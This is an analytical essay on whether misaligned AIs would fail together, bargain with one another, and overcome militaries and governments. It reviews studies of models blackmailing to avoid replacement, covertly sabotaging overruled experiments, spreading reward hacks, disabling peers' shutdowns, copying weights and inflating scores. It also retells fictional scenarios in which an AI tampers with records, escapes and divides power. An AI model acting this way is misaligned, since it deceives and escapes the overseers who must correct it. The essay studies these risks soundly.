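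*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen 2026) found a similar excess in practice. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of AIs predicted 2.1 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.7 to 3.4 times the prediction. If misalignment behaves the same way, tests that compare two AIs at a time will underestimate the chance that all the AIs fail together.

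High correlations between the errors of different developers' models can overstate how alike the models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so much of this correlation may come from the events rather than from similarities between the models.

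In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared it to a river. A DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model both began an advertisement for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". On average, responses from two different models were 71 to 82 percent similar, as measured by a program that compares meanings.

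Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that Jiang and colleagues had used responses to unrelated requests as their baseline. Two responses to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still passed the 80 percent mark that the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. It's hard to tell how much of it is specific to AI, because there were no human responses for comparison.

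### A shared flaw is not a shared goal

All of these studies measure what models know or how they write. Two AIs could get the same chemistry question wrong even if one were loyal to people and the other were planning a takeover. And even if all AIs were misaligned at once, they might want incompatible things. If every company's training produced an AI that wanted as much computing power as possible for itself, misalignment would be perfectly correlated, yet each AI would have reason to oppose the others.

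Correlated misalignment undermines the hope that a minority of AIs will be loyal, but people might still benefit from rivalry among the disloyal ones. People would lose that benefit if the AIs wanted the same outcome and did not care which of them brought it about. Hubinger expected similar AIs to cooperate easily. A critic replied that humans are very similar and still fail to cooperate, and that even identical systems can come into conflict if each cares about itself in particular.

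Staged tests of bad behavior come closer to measuring misalignment than exam questions do. In 2025, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer 96 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. Models from five developers thus failed in the same way at similar rates. Anthropic concluded that current safety training did not reliably prevent such behavior.

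But the researchers had deliberately closed off the ethical options, and almost any group of models will look alike in a test that puts them under enough pressure. The models also acted to save themselves, and self-preservation would not give them a reason to help one another.

### Where developers' models differ

A year later, models from different developers looked less alike. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the role of a research agent whose managers had overruled its objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs combined.

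Open interference was common, but its rate varied widely even between models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs, while Opus 4.7 did so in two. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates, because they developed the scenario by testing it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and other models might fail in a different scenario. If they do, that would still be somewhat reassuring, because AIs that go wrong in different situations are less likely to all go wrong at once.

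Models also disagree about ordinary values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used AI to write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from four developers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while Gemini gave more weight to emotional depth and OpenAI's models to efficiency. The requests were meant to provoke disagreement, so the models would presumably differ less in everyday use.

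*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes similar variety when users press models to act against their trained values. The six models tested, each a leading model from a different developer, differed in how far they gave way and how they responded. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with nearly identical reasoning scores can react in opposite ways to a user's mistaken premise, and concludes that alignment is a design choice. This could explain why models seem to converge on exams and diverge in character, since all developers want correct answers but they want different personalities.

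Models from different developers differ in their bias toward their own makers. According to *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude models gave answers more favorable to their own company in two tests, one of which asked how likely an AI bubble was to burst within five years. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini models leaned against Google. Favoring a company in a forecast is far from siding with it in a conflict, but these results show that similar training can produce models with different attitudes toward their developers.

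These differences count against the strongest version of Hubinger's forecast and support his critic's point about fine-tuning. But they mostly concern traits that developers can see and adjust. None of these tests would reveal a goal that an AI hides until it can win. If the methods that developers share tend to produce such a goal, AIs with very different personalities could all have it.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

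AIs can also become more alike after deployment, by learning from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade code that merely satisfied the test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task honestly.

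When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw one in the record cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments, because Vaid planted only one of the cheaters in each network. A problem that invites cheating makes both an agent and its neighbors more likely to cheat, even if they don't influence each other.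 But the experiments as a whole show that testing AIs one at a time isn't enough to establish that they will fail independently.

One aligned AI among many could be very valuable, but perhaps only if it warns the others before bad behavior has succeeded. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When one honest teammate posted a warning, only 12 did, and after two warnings only two did. Those submissions carried no labels, but when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

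The results don't apply equally to every developer's models. One OpenAI model accounted for four-fifths of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not reflect a lasting difference between the companies, since Vaid notes that other researchers found that an older Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

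The habit also weakened when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 percent if they had not. After the handover, the figure was 39 percent. An agent that copies a teammate's shortcut has not necessarily adopted its teammate's goals, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether AIs would join one another in a takeover.

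### Variety by design

Developers could make their AIs fail more independently by using different alignment methods. Suppose the best available method has a 30 percent chance of working, and all five developers use it and succeed or fail together. If they instead used five unrelated methods, each with only a 10 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one aligned AI would rise to 41 percent. But no company has much reason to choose a worse method, and if people needed a majority of the AIs to be aligned, it would be better for every developer to use the best one.

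Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue the methods that companies find too expensive. They also point to two methods of moderate cost that have different weaknesses. In AI debate, two AIs argue before a human judge and expose each other's errors. This could fail if the AIs colluded. In representation engineering, researchers look for concepts such as honesty inside a model and adjust them. Collusion doesn't threaten this method, but a model that learned to deceive early in training might. If the two methods can be combined, at least one would still work under almost every failure condition Dung and Mai list.

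A slow takeoff would leave time to develop such alternatives and to notice a shared flaw before AIs became strong enough to exploit it, but it would also give companies more time to copy one another. In a fast takeoff, a project might be able to keep up only by stealing the leader's model, which would add a competitor without adding a different kind of AI.

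## Whether AIs can make agreements that hold, and whether humans are included

Misaligned AIs with different goals could avoid fighting by agreeing to divide up what they want. This works only if each AI can rely on the others to keep the agreement. Humans would get a share only if they took part in the bargaining or some AI faithfully represented them.

### Why rivals fight when both would prefer a deal

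War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states sometimes fight anyway. Suppose two rivals, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A then expects *p* − *a* from war, while B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. Any peaceful split that gives A between

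*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

is better than war for both.

If A has a 30 percent chance of winning a war and fighting would reduce each side's expected share by 0.1, both prefer any split that gives A between 0.2 and 0.4. At 0.3, for example, A gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it expects from war, and B gets 0.7 instead of 0.6.

Fearon gave two main reasons why rivals might still fail to reach such a deal. The first is that they disagree about who would win, and neither can trust the other's claims about its strength because both have a reason to bluff. If A and B each think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.6 from war, and no split can give both of them that much.

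The other reason is a commitment problem, which can cause war even if both sides know everything about each other. Suppose a prize is worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and the winner of a war keeps it for both years. Both sides know that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 now to 0.7 next year. If B fights now, it expects 2 × 0.7 − 0.1, or 1.3, where 0.1 is what B loses by fighting. If B waits, A can demand 0.8 next year, because by then B would expect only 0.2 from a war. Even if A let B have everything this year, B would get only 1.2 in total, so B attacks now.

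Both would do better if A took 0.3 in each year. A would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war, and B would get 1.4 instead of 1.3. But A can't credibly promise to accept 0.3 next year, when it will be able to get 0.8. Fearon pointed out that a declining state in this position fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and not necessarily a later attack.

Small shifts in power are less dangerous. In this example, A can buy B off as long as A's chance next year is no higher than 0.6. Powell (2006) likewise found that large, rapid shifts can make bargaining break down. States usually gain on one another over decades, but an AI project could overtake another in months, so AIs may face this problem more often than states do.

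An advantage from striking first also makes deals harder to keep. Fearon compared it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a shootout, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two evenly matched AIs each have a 65 percent chance of winning if they strike first, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting. Each then expects a surprise attack to be worth 55 percent of the prize, so an equal split won't satisfy either. Fearon doubted that this alone has caused many wars, since the great powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. It could matter more between AIs if one successful hack could disable a rival.

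### Promises written in code

States can't prove what they will do next year, but computer programs might be able to, because one program can read another. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses this to solve the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, they might get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each.

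Now suppose that each player writes a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player had submitted a different program, the other player's program would have defected, and the player who deviated would have gotten at most 1.

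Tennenholtz proved that programs can support a much wider range of agreements in the same way. Roughly, they can support any possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure with all the others working against it. These agreements can be unfair to humans, because if two AIs together could reduce humans to nothing, programs could support a deal that left humans with nothing.

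The matching rule is fragile, because a single extra space in one program would make both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that look for a mathematical proof about how the other will behave. These programs can cooperate without being identical, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler rule, which is to cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its choice. If that probability is 5 percent, two such programs simulate each other about 20 levels deep on average before one cooperates outright.

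Modern AIs are much harder to read than these programs. Nobody knows how to prove from a neural network's weights what it will do in a situation as complicated as a struggle for power. But checking whether two files are identical is easy, so copies of one model could use Tennenholtz's rule even when models from rival companies could not. The copies would also need to compare their instructions and memories, since differences in these can make the same weights behave differently.

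An AI could also show its rival one set of weights and run another. That can't happen in Tennenholtz's game, because a computer that both players trust runs the programs they submitted. Two AIs in separate data centers would need something similar, such as tamper-proof chips, and each would have to believe that the other hadn't found a way around them. A developer might also retrain an AI after it made a sincere promise, leaving a model that no longer intended to keep that promise.

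### Merging and joint successors

Two AIs could avoid relying on trust by handing their power to a single AI that pursues both their goals. Suppose X would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war against Y, and the war would destroy a fifth of everything. X then expects 48 percent of what exists now, and Y expects 32 percent. If they instead built a successor that devoted 60 percent of its resources to X's goals and 40 percent to Y's, both would do better. It wouldn't matter which of them would have grown faster, because neither would have any power left.

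But the successor might not turn out as planned. If it has a probability *q* of honoring the deal and otherwise leaves both AIs with nothing, X prefers it to war when 0.6*q* is more than 0.48, so *q* must be above 80 percent. The threshold is the same for Y. In general, the chance of success must exceed the fraction of resources that would survive a war, so AIs that expected a very destructive war would accept a riskier successor.

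Misaligned AIs would have reason to worry about this, since their own developers failed to give them the intended goals. X and Y would have to solve the same problem while each suspected the other of secretly biasing the result. They would also be vulnerable during the handover, because the other could attack whichever gave up its chips first. Handing over power in many small steps would reduce the gain from cheating at any one step, but it would take time, and humans might notice.

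### A fictional deal among three AIs

The AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* includes a merger and a joint successor. It is fiction, but the author tried to work out what capable AIs would do at each step. It begins in 2027 with the American company OpenBrain a month ahead of two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and more than six months ahead of China's DeepCent.

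One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. The company more than doubles the share of its computing power it devotes to safety. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to train a model called Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned. OpenBrain devotes much less to safety, and its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned.

In one scenario, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and merges with DeepCent's misaligned model. According to the author, each AI would like to cooperate while that is useful and then seize power alone. They stay together because neither becomes strong enough to do without the other.

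In October, a leaked memo reveals the evidence against Agent-4, and the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other's alignment. They spend a week decoding each other's memories, but Agent-4 has tampered with its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

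By then Agent-4 has copied itself abroad. It publishes its weights and offers its help to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen accept. Some put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles, and it secretly gains access to military software in other countries. The United States responds with trade restrictions and offers 15 percent of its AI computing power to countries that allow inspections.

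Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, now called Deep-2, estimate that they have a 10 percent chance of taking over. They can't wait for a better chance, because the United States has far more computing power and Elara-3 will soon surpass them. They are in the same position as B in Fearon's model. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data center, but the United States limits its retaliation and the wider war the two AIs hoped for doesn't happen. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then contact Elara-3 and propose a settlement.

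Deep-2 gets 50 percent of outer space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 manages the other 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 can also do as it likes with Earth. To stop the balance of power from shifting, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and ban AI research, and inspectors check that nobody cheats. Meanwhile, the three AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's AI chips. Publicly, its job is to enforce an arms control treaty. It will also enforce the division of space, which only a few senior American officials know about. The deal holds, and humans eventually settle their quarter.

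The AIs get 75 percent of space although they had only a 10 percent chance of winning. In Fearon's model, with *p* at 0.1, that is possible only if the human side considers the damage from a war at least as bad as losing 65 percent of everything at stake. It might, because in the scenario Elara-3 wants to prevent mass death and, like the people it represents, would rather have a small share than risk losing everything. The other two AIs are far more willing to gamble. A share of space is also a poor measure of what people care about, since Earth and a quarter of the galaxies might satisfy most of them.

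The race ending of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, also has a Consensus-1. OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. That successor and China's leading AI, which is also misaligned, jointly design Consensus-1, which people believe will keep the peace. No aligned AI takes part, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone. The deal among AIs is stable in both stories, but the human share ranges from a quarter of space to nothing.

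Two scenarios in which AIs build a joint successor are weak evidence that real AIs would do so, because the same group wrote both. The newer scenario's author says he took the joint successor, Consensus-1, from *AI 2027* after two other endings ran into problems. He doesn't know whether this reflects reality or just a lack of imagination. He is also more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, and he let the deal hold partly because a breakdown was harder to model. Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenario, finds its ending a little too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in the group's war games.

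In the newer scenario, humans benefit only if the AI bargaining for them is aligned. China's leaders rely on Deep-2, which never tells them about the division of space, and they later lose power. Most other governments don't know about the division either. The Americans do much better because Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House and has enough computing power behind it to be worth bargaining with.

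### Could humans bargain for themselves?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs with roughly human-level power and concludes that war is a serious risk. He argues that the two sides would probably disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, no such war has ever happened, and many people would find it hard to believe that a machine could defeat them. The balance of power would also keep changing as developers built better AIs, possibly in sudden jumps.

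Some of the most obvious compromises would shift power between the two sides. Humans might ask for a reliable off switch, and an AI might ask for permission to improve itself. Whoever won that concession could then demand more in the next negotiation. Such disputes are hard to handle in Fearon's model because a settlement changes *p*, the probability that one side would win a conflict.

Goldstein adds that humans and AIs would find it hard to limit a war once it began. Human enemies often observe limits that both sides recognize without negotiating, such as stopping at a river or not using poison gas. These limits are easier to keep if each side can retaliate in kind when the other breaks them. But an AI may have no civilians or cities of its own to protect, and its data centers may be inside human cities.

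His remedies include better tests of AI capabilities, a cap on how fast capabilities grow, and a physical territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect. He also mentions a published price list, which the physicist Leo Szilard proposed for nuclear war in 1955. Applied to AIs, the list would match each human city with a particular cluster of computers, so that each side knew in advance what it would lose by attacking. A territory might reassure AIs and make them easier to retaliate against, but it would also give misaligned AIs a base.

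### Contracts and property for AIs

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal route to peace. Under current law, AIs are property. An owner may shut down or retrain a misaligned AI, and the police and courts would support the owner, so the AI has little to lose by resisting. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma with these illustrative payoffs:

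| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack would be useless, because if either side broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Peace becomes valuable because it allows such trades to continue. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking.

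Whether this works depends on how long an AI expects trade to last. If each trade has a probability *r* of being the last, perhaps because a company retires the AI or a legislature repeals its rights, the expected gain from trading is 3/*r*. This gain exceeds 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06 percent. With one trade a day, the chance of trade ending within a year would have to stay below about 20 percent, but developers now replace their models every few months. Salib and Goldstein leave out this discounting, writing that it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if *r* is above the threshold, no number of trades is enough. More frequent or more valuable trades would help, as would letting an AI leave its property to a successor that shared its goals.

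Each side also has to expect the other to keep trading, because a trader who is attacked gets nothing. If a long future of trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice if the other side is at least 17 percent likely to trade too. If it is worth only 5,001, each side has to be 99.9 percent sure that the other will trade. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans would then be giving up profits they could have taken, which would make their intentions more believable.

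Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a study which found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1913 and went to war the next year.

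AIs would also have to keep wanting something from humans. An AI that was better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers if it could spend its own time on more valuable research. But it would stop if the energy and land that people need could instead support machines that did the same work. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would end if AIs ran short of something humans need to survive, and that rights would not restrain an AI that could win a war while losing almost nothing.

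Rights could even help an AI become that powerful, because it could save and invest its earnings. Salib and Goldstein would bar AIs with rights from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. They would also require AIs to keep records of how they use their computing power, which people would then have to verify.

Thane Ruthenis's objection that humans can't verify a much smarter AI's promises also applies here. The AI Futures scenario's author agrees that humans couldn't get credible promises from AIs like Agent-4 and Deep-2. Much weaker AIs have already won people's trust and betrayed it. CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, outplayed the average skilled human partly by persuading people to form alliances that it later broke.

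Small trades avoid part of this problem. For example, a hospital can test an AI's vaccine before anyone pays for it, but the trade doesn't reveal what the AI does with its earnings. The AI can't verify human intentions either, and a legislature that grants it rights one year can repeal them the next. Constitutions and independent courts make repeal harder, but they may not stop a government that is frightened enough to declare an emergency.

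Legal rights for AIs might also give humans a useful role in deals among AIs. Two AIs that couldn't read each other's weights, and didn't trust a joint successor, could still sign a contract that a human court would enforce. They would then have a reason not to destroy the courts. This protection would last only until they could build something like Consensus-1.

### Do today's models protect one another?

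There is little experimental evidence about bargains among AIs with conflicting goals. The best-known recent experiment addresses a simpler question, whether a model will protect another model without being asked. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested eight leading models from American and Chinese developers. Each worked for a fictional company and had to evaluate another AI or manage the server that held that AI's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown or deletion. The model also learned from company records or its own memory whether the other AI had been a good partner.

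All eight models sometimes protected the other AI. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or behaved properly only when they thought someone was watching. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a friendly partner's shutdown in 99.7 percent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied its partner's weights in up to 97 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical. Models protected even uncooperative partners, though less often. They also protected themselves more when a partner was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31 percent of the time with a partner and 1 percent without one.

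Google DeepMind had reported earlier in the year that models rarely tried to save themselves unless their instructions stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, told Kahn that her team's instructions did not do this. But she said nobody yet knows why the models behaved as they did. They might have been playing a role, imitating stories in their training data, or applying what they had learned about avoiding harm too broadly.

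*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) replicated the main tests on five of the models. In most scenarios, models again protected good partners more than bad ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran its own tests on Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the model. The most striking numbers, which came from Gemini 3 Flash, are therefore among the least reliable. Both teams also used an AI to score some of the behavior, which could have introduced errors.

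To test whether AIs were protecting their own kind, the replication also replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI had. This behavior looks more like misplaced sympathy for a colleague than loyalty to other AIs. It would still be a problem for any company that relies on one AI to report another's faults, because the monitor might cover for the other AI.

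Training may change how models protect their partners without making them do it much less. In the small open model OLMo-3-7B, the combined rate of the four behaviors was 16.3 percent after the first training stage the replication tested and 15.1 percent after the last. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, but the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5 percent. A company that tested only for copied weights would have greatly overestimated how well the training worked.

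The agents that escaped inside OpenAI in 2026 went further, setting up a message board and taking unauthorized actions to help one another. But those agents were working on similar tasks, and the models in the Berkeley study weren't competing with the AIs they protected. Neither case shows whether AIs would keep a deal when they could gain by breaking it. To find out, researchers could give two models conflicting goals, let them negotiate, and then give one of them a chance to gain by cheating. Adding a human negotiator would test whether the models kept their promises to people as often as to each other.

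## What governments, armies and companies add to the balance

AIs that agreed among themselves to take power would still face human institutions. Governments command soldiers and can order a data center to close, and companies own many of the machines that AIs run on. These institutions would provide much of the resistance to a takeover, although some of their leaders might help the AIs.

### Three routes to hard power

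Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that it would be much harder for an AI to overthrow governments by force than many AI safety researchers suppose. Jake Steckler is a researcher at the policy institute GovAI and a former US Army aviation officer. He considers three routes, which an AI could combine:

1. It seizes weapons that armies already have, most likely AI-enabled drones.
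2. It builds its own weapons, in automated factories or by persuading people to make them.
3. It gets armies to stand down, by threatening or persuading their leaders or by gaining control of something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal.

The first route is difficult because armed forces are large, scattered and mostly offline. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Their equipment is generally guarded, needs a crew and has no internet connection. When Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, he was responsible for roughly $400 million of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

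Armies also replace old equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler expects the other routes to take a long time too, during which people would become more alert to the danger. On the third route, an AI that won over a general would still need the troops to obey the general's order to stand down.

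He concedes that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but his case rests on how many there are. If a takeover requires five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 3 percent. This assumes that the steps are independent, but one very capable AI might succeed at all of them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the AI is so capable that each step is 90 percent likely to succeed, and otherwise each step is 40 percent likely to succeed. Each step still has a 50 percent chance on average, but the chance that all five succeed rises to about 13 percent.

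Equipment that works offline still needs fuel, spare parts and orders. Steckler's helicopters could have flown without the internet or the power grid, but probably not for many weeks. His evidence is strongest against a sudden seizure of today's weapons and weaker against a long campaign to cut off supplies.

### How rivalry could make armies dependent

Cotra expects every country's military to depend wholly on AI eventually, because nothing else will protect it against other countries' AI-run militaries. She thinks that if the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals.

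The war in Ukraine shows how this pressure works. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have a reason to build drones that can operate without that link. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. It also cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An army that refused to use it would need about five times as many drones for the same number to reach their targets.

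These drones are still far from autonomous, and each needs at least one human pilot. Some units have connected the pilot and drone with a fiber-optic cable instead of relying on AI. The best object-recognition programs that can run on small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. An AI would also struggle to hijack a drone that carries a small, specialized program and receives no signals. Autonomy that protects against jamming may therefore protect against hacking too, unless somebody put a flaw in the program beforehand.

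Armies may come to depend on AI for information sooner than for weapons. The American targeting system Maven once helped staff process fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000, according to an official whom Steckler cites. That is one target every 17 seconds, so ten people on duty around the clock would have less than three minutes for each. A misaligned AI that chose what to show them could influence where the army fired without controlling any weapons.

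Steckler expects that slow military procedures and a shortage of industrial capacity will hold back wider adoption in peacetime. The Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. A major war with a country such as China would remove most of these barriers, but not all. The United States would still need substitutes for Chinese drone parts, for example, and these don't yet exist.

Steckler and Cotra disagree less than it first appears. Cotra describes where military competition eventually leads, while Steckler doubts that armies will reach that point soon or irreversibly. The speed of takeoff therefore affects how much armies would depend on AI. If takeoff lasted a few months, an AI would face armies that still relied mostly on people. If it lasted ten years, people would have more time to prepare, but armies would also have more time to become dependent on AI.

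### How much dependence would be decisive?

An army can use AI everywhere and still be able to fight without it. A better measure of dependence is how much strength people would keep if the AI turned against them. Let *f* be the share of an army's strength that an AI would control in a revolt. The rest, 1 − *f*, would still obey people, but it would lose some of its effectiveness if it relied on AI for communications, targeting or supplies. Let *u* be the fraction it kept. The AI's side is stronger if

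*f* > *u*(1 − *f*),

which is the same as *f* > *u*/(1 + *u*).

| Effectiveness that human-run units keep without AI (*u*) | Share of the army that an AI needs (*f*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% |

If Steckler is right about the American military's equipment, its *u* is now high and its *f* is close to zero. The danger grows if *u* falls or *f* rises. An army could give AI control of only a fifth of its weapons and still be vulnerable if its other units had forgotten how to find targets or move supplies without AI. Regular exercises with the AI switched off would keep *u* high, but they take money and training time, and a country that feels threatened may decide it can't spare either.

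A revolt might also succeed with less than the table suggests. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Soldiers often stand aside because they expect the plotters to win or don't much care who governs. They would have more reason to resist a machine that openly seized power, so an AI would probably do better to act through a human leader.

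### Deterrence by sabotage

Armies also affect the balance by threatening other countries' AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because an attack would bring devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs and, if necessary, escalate to missile strikes on its data centers.

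If a state's AI project came close to dominance, its rivals would have reason to act, because the state could either use a superintelligent AI against them or lose control of it and put everyone at risk. They wouldn't need to know whether the AI was aligned before acting. This is an advantage over defenses that depend on detecting misalignment, which a scheming AI would try to hide.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because data centers are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that states tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, so that a small attack doesn't start a war by mistake. They also recommend building data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and letting outsiders see some of what happens inside. A state that can't see a rival's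 project may attack a harmless one or overlook a dangerous one.

MAIM can fail at several points, starting with detection. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states can't reliably observe how close their rivals are to superintelligence. Satellites can easily photograph a large data center but can't detect a better training method. Threats of sabotage could also make projects more secretive. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its weapons program in secret.

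Even a state that detected a dangerous project might not act in time. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which the front-runner is caught, offers token concessions and uses the extra months to finish. As a precedent, it cites the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, which foreign inspectors first visited two years after a defector's revelations. If rivals needed two months to notice a project, one to agree on a response and one to carry it out, they would act in time in a two-year takeoff but not in a three-month one.

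Analysts at RAND, an American research organization, pointed out in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than MAIM's name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state has to strike first, at a country that may not have attacked anyone, and risk a nuclear war by doing so. Its leaders may not believe they would carry out the threat, and the other side would then have little reason to believe it.

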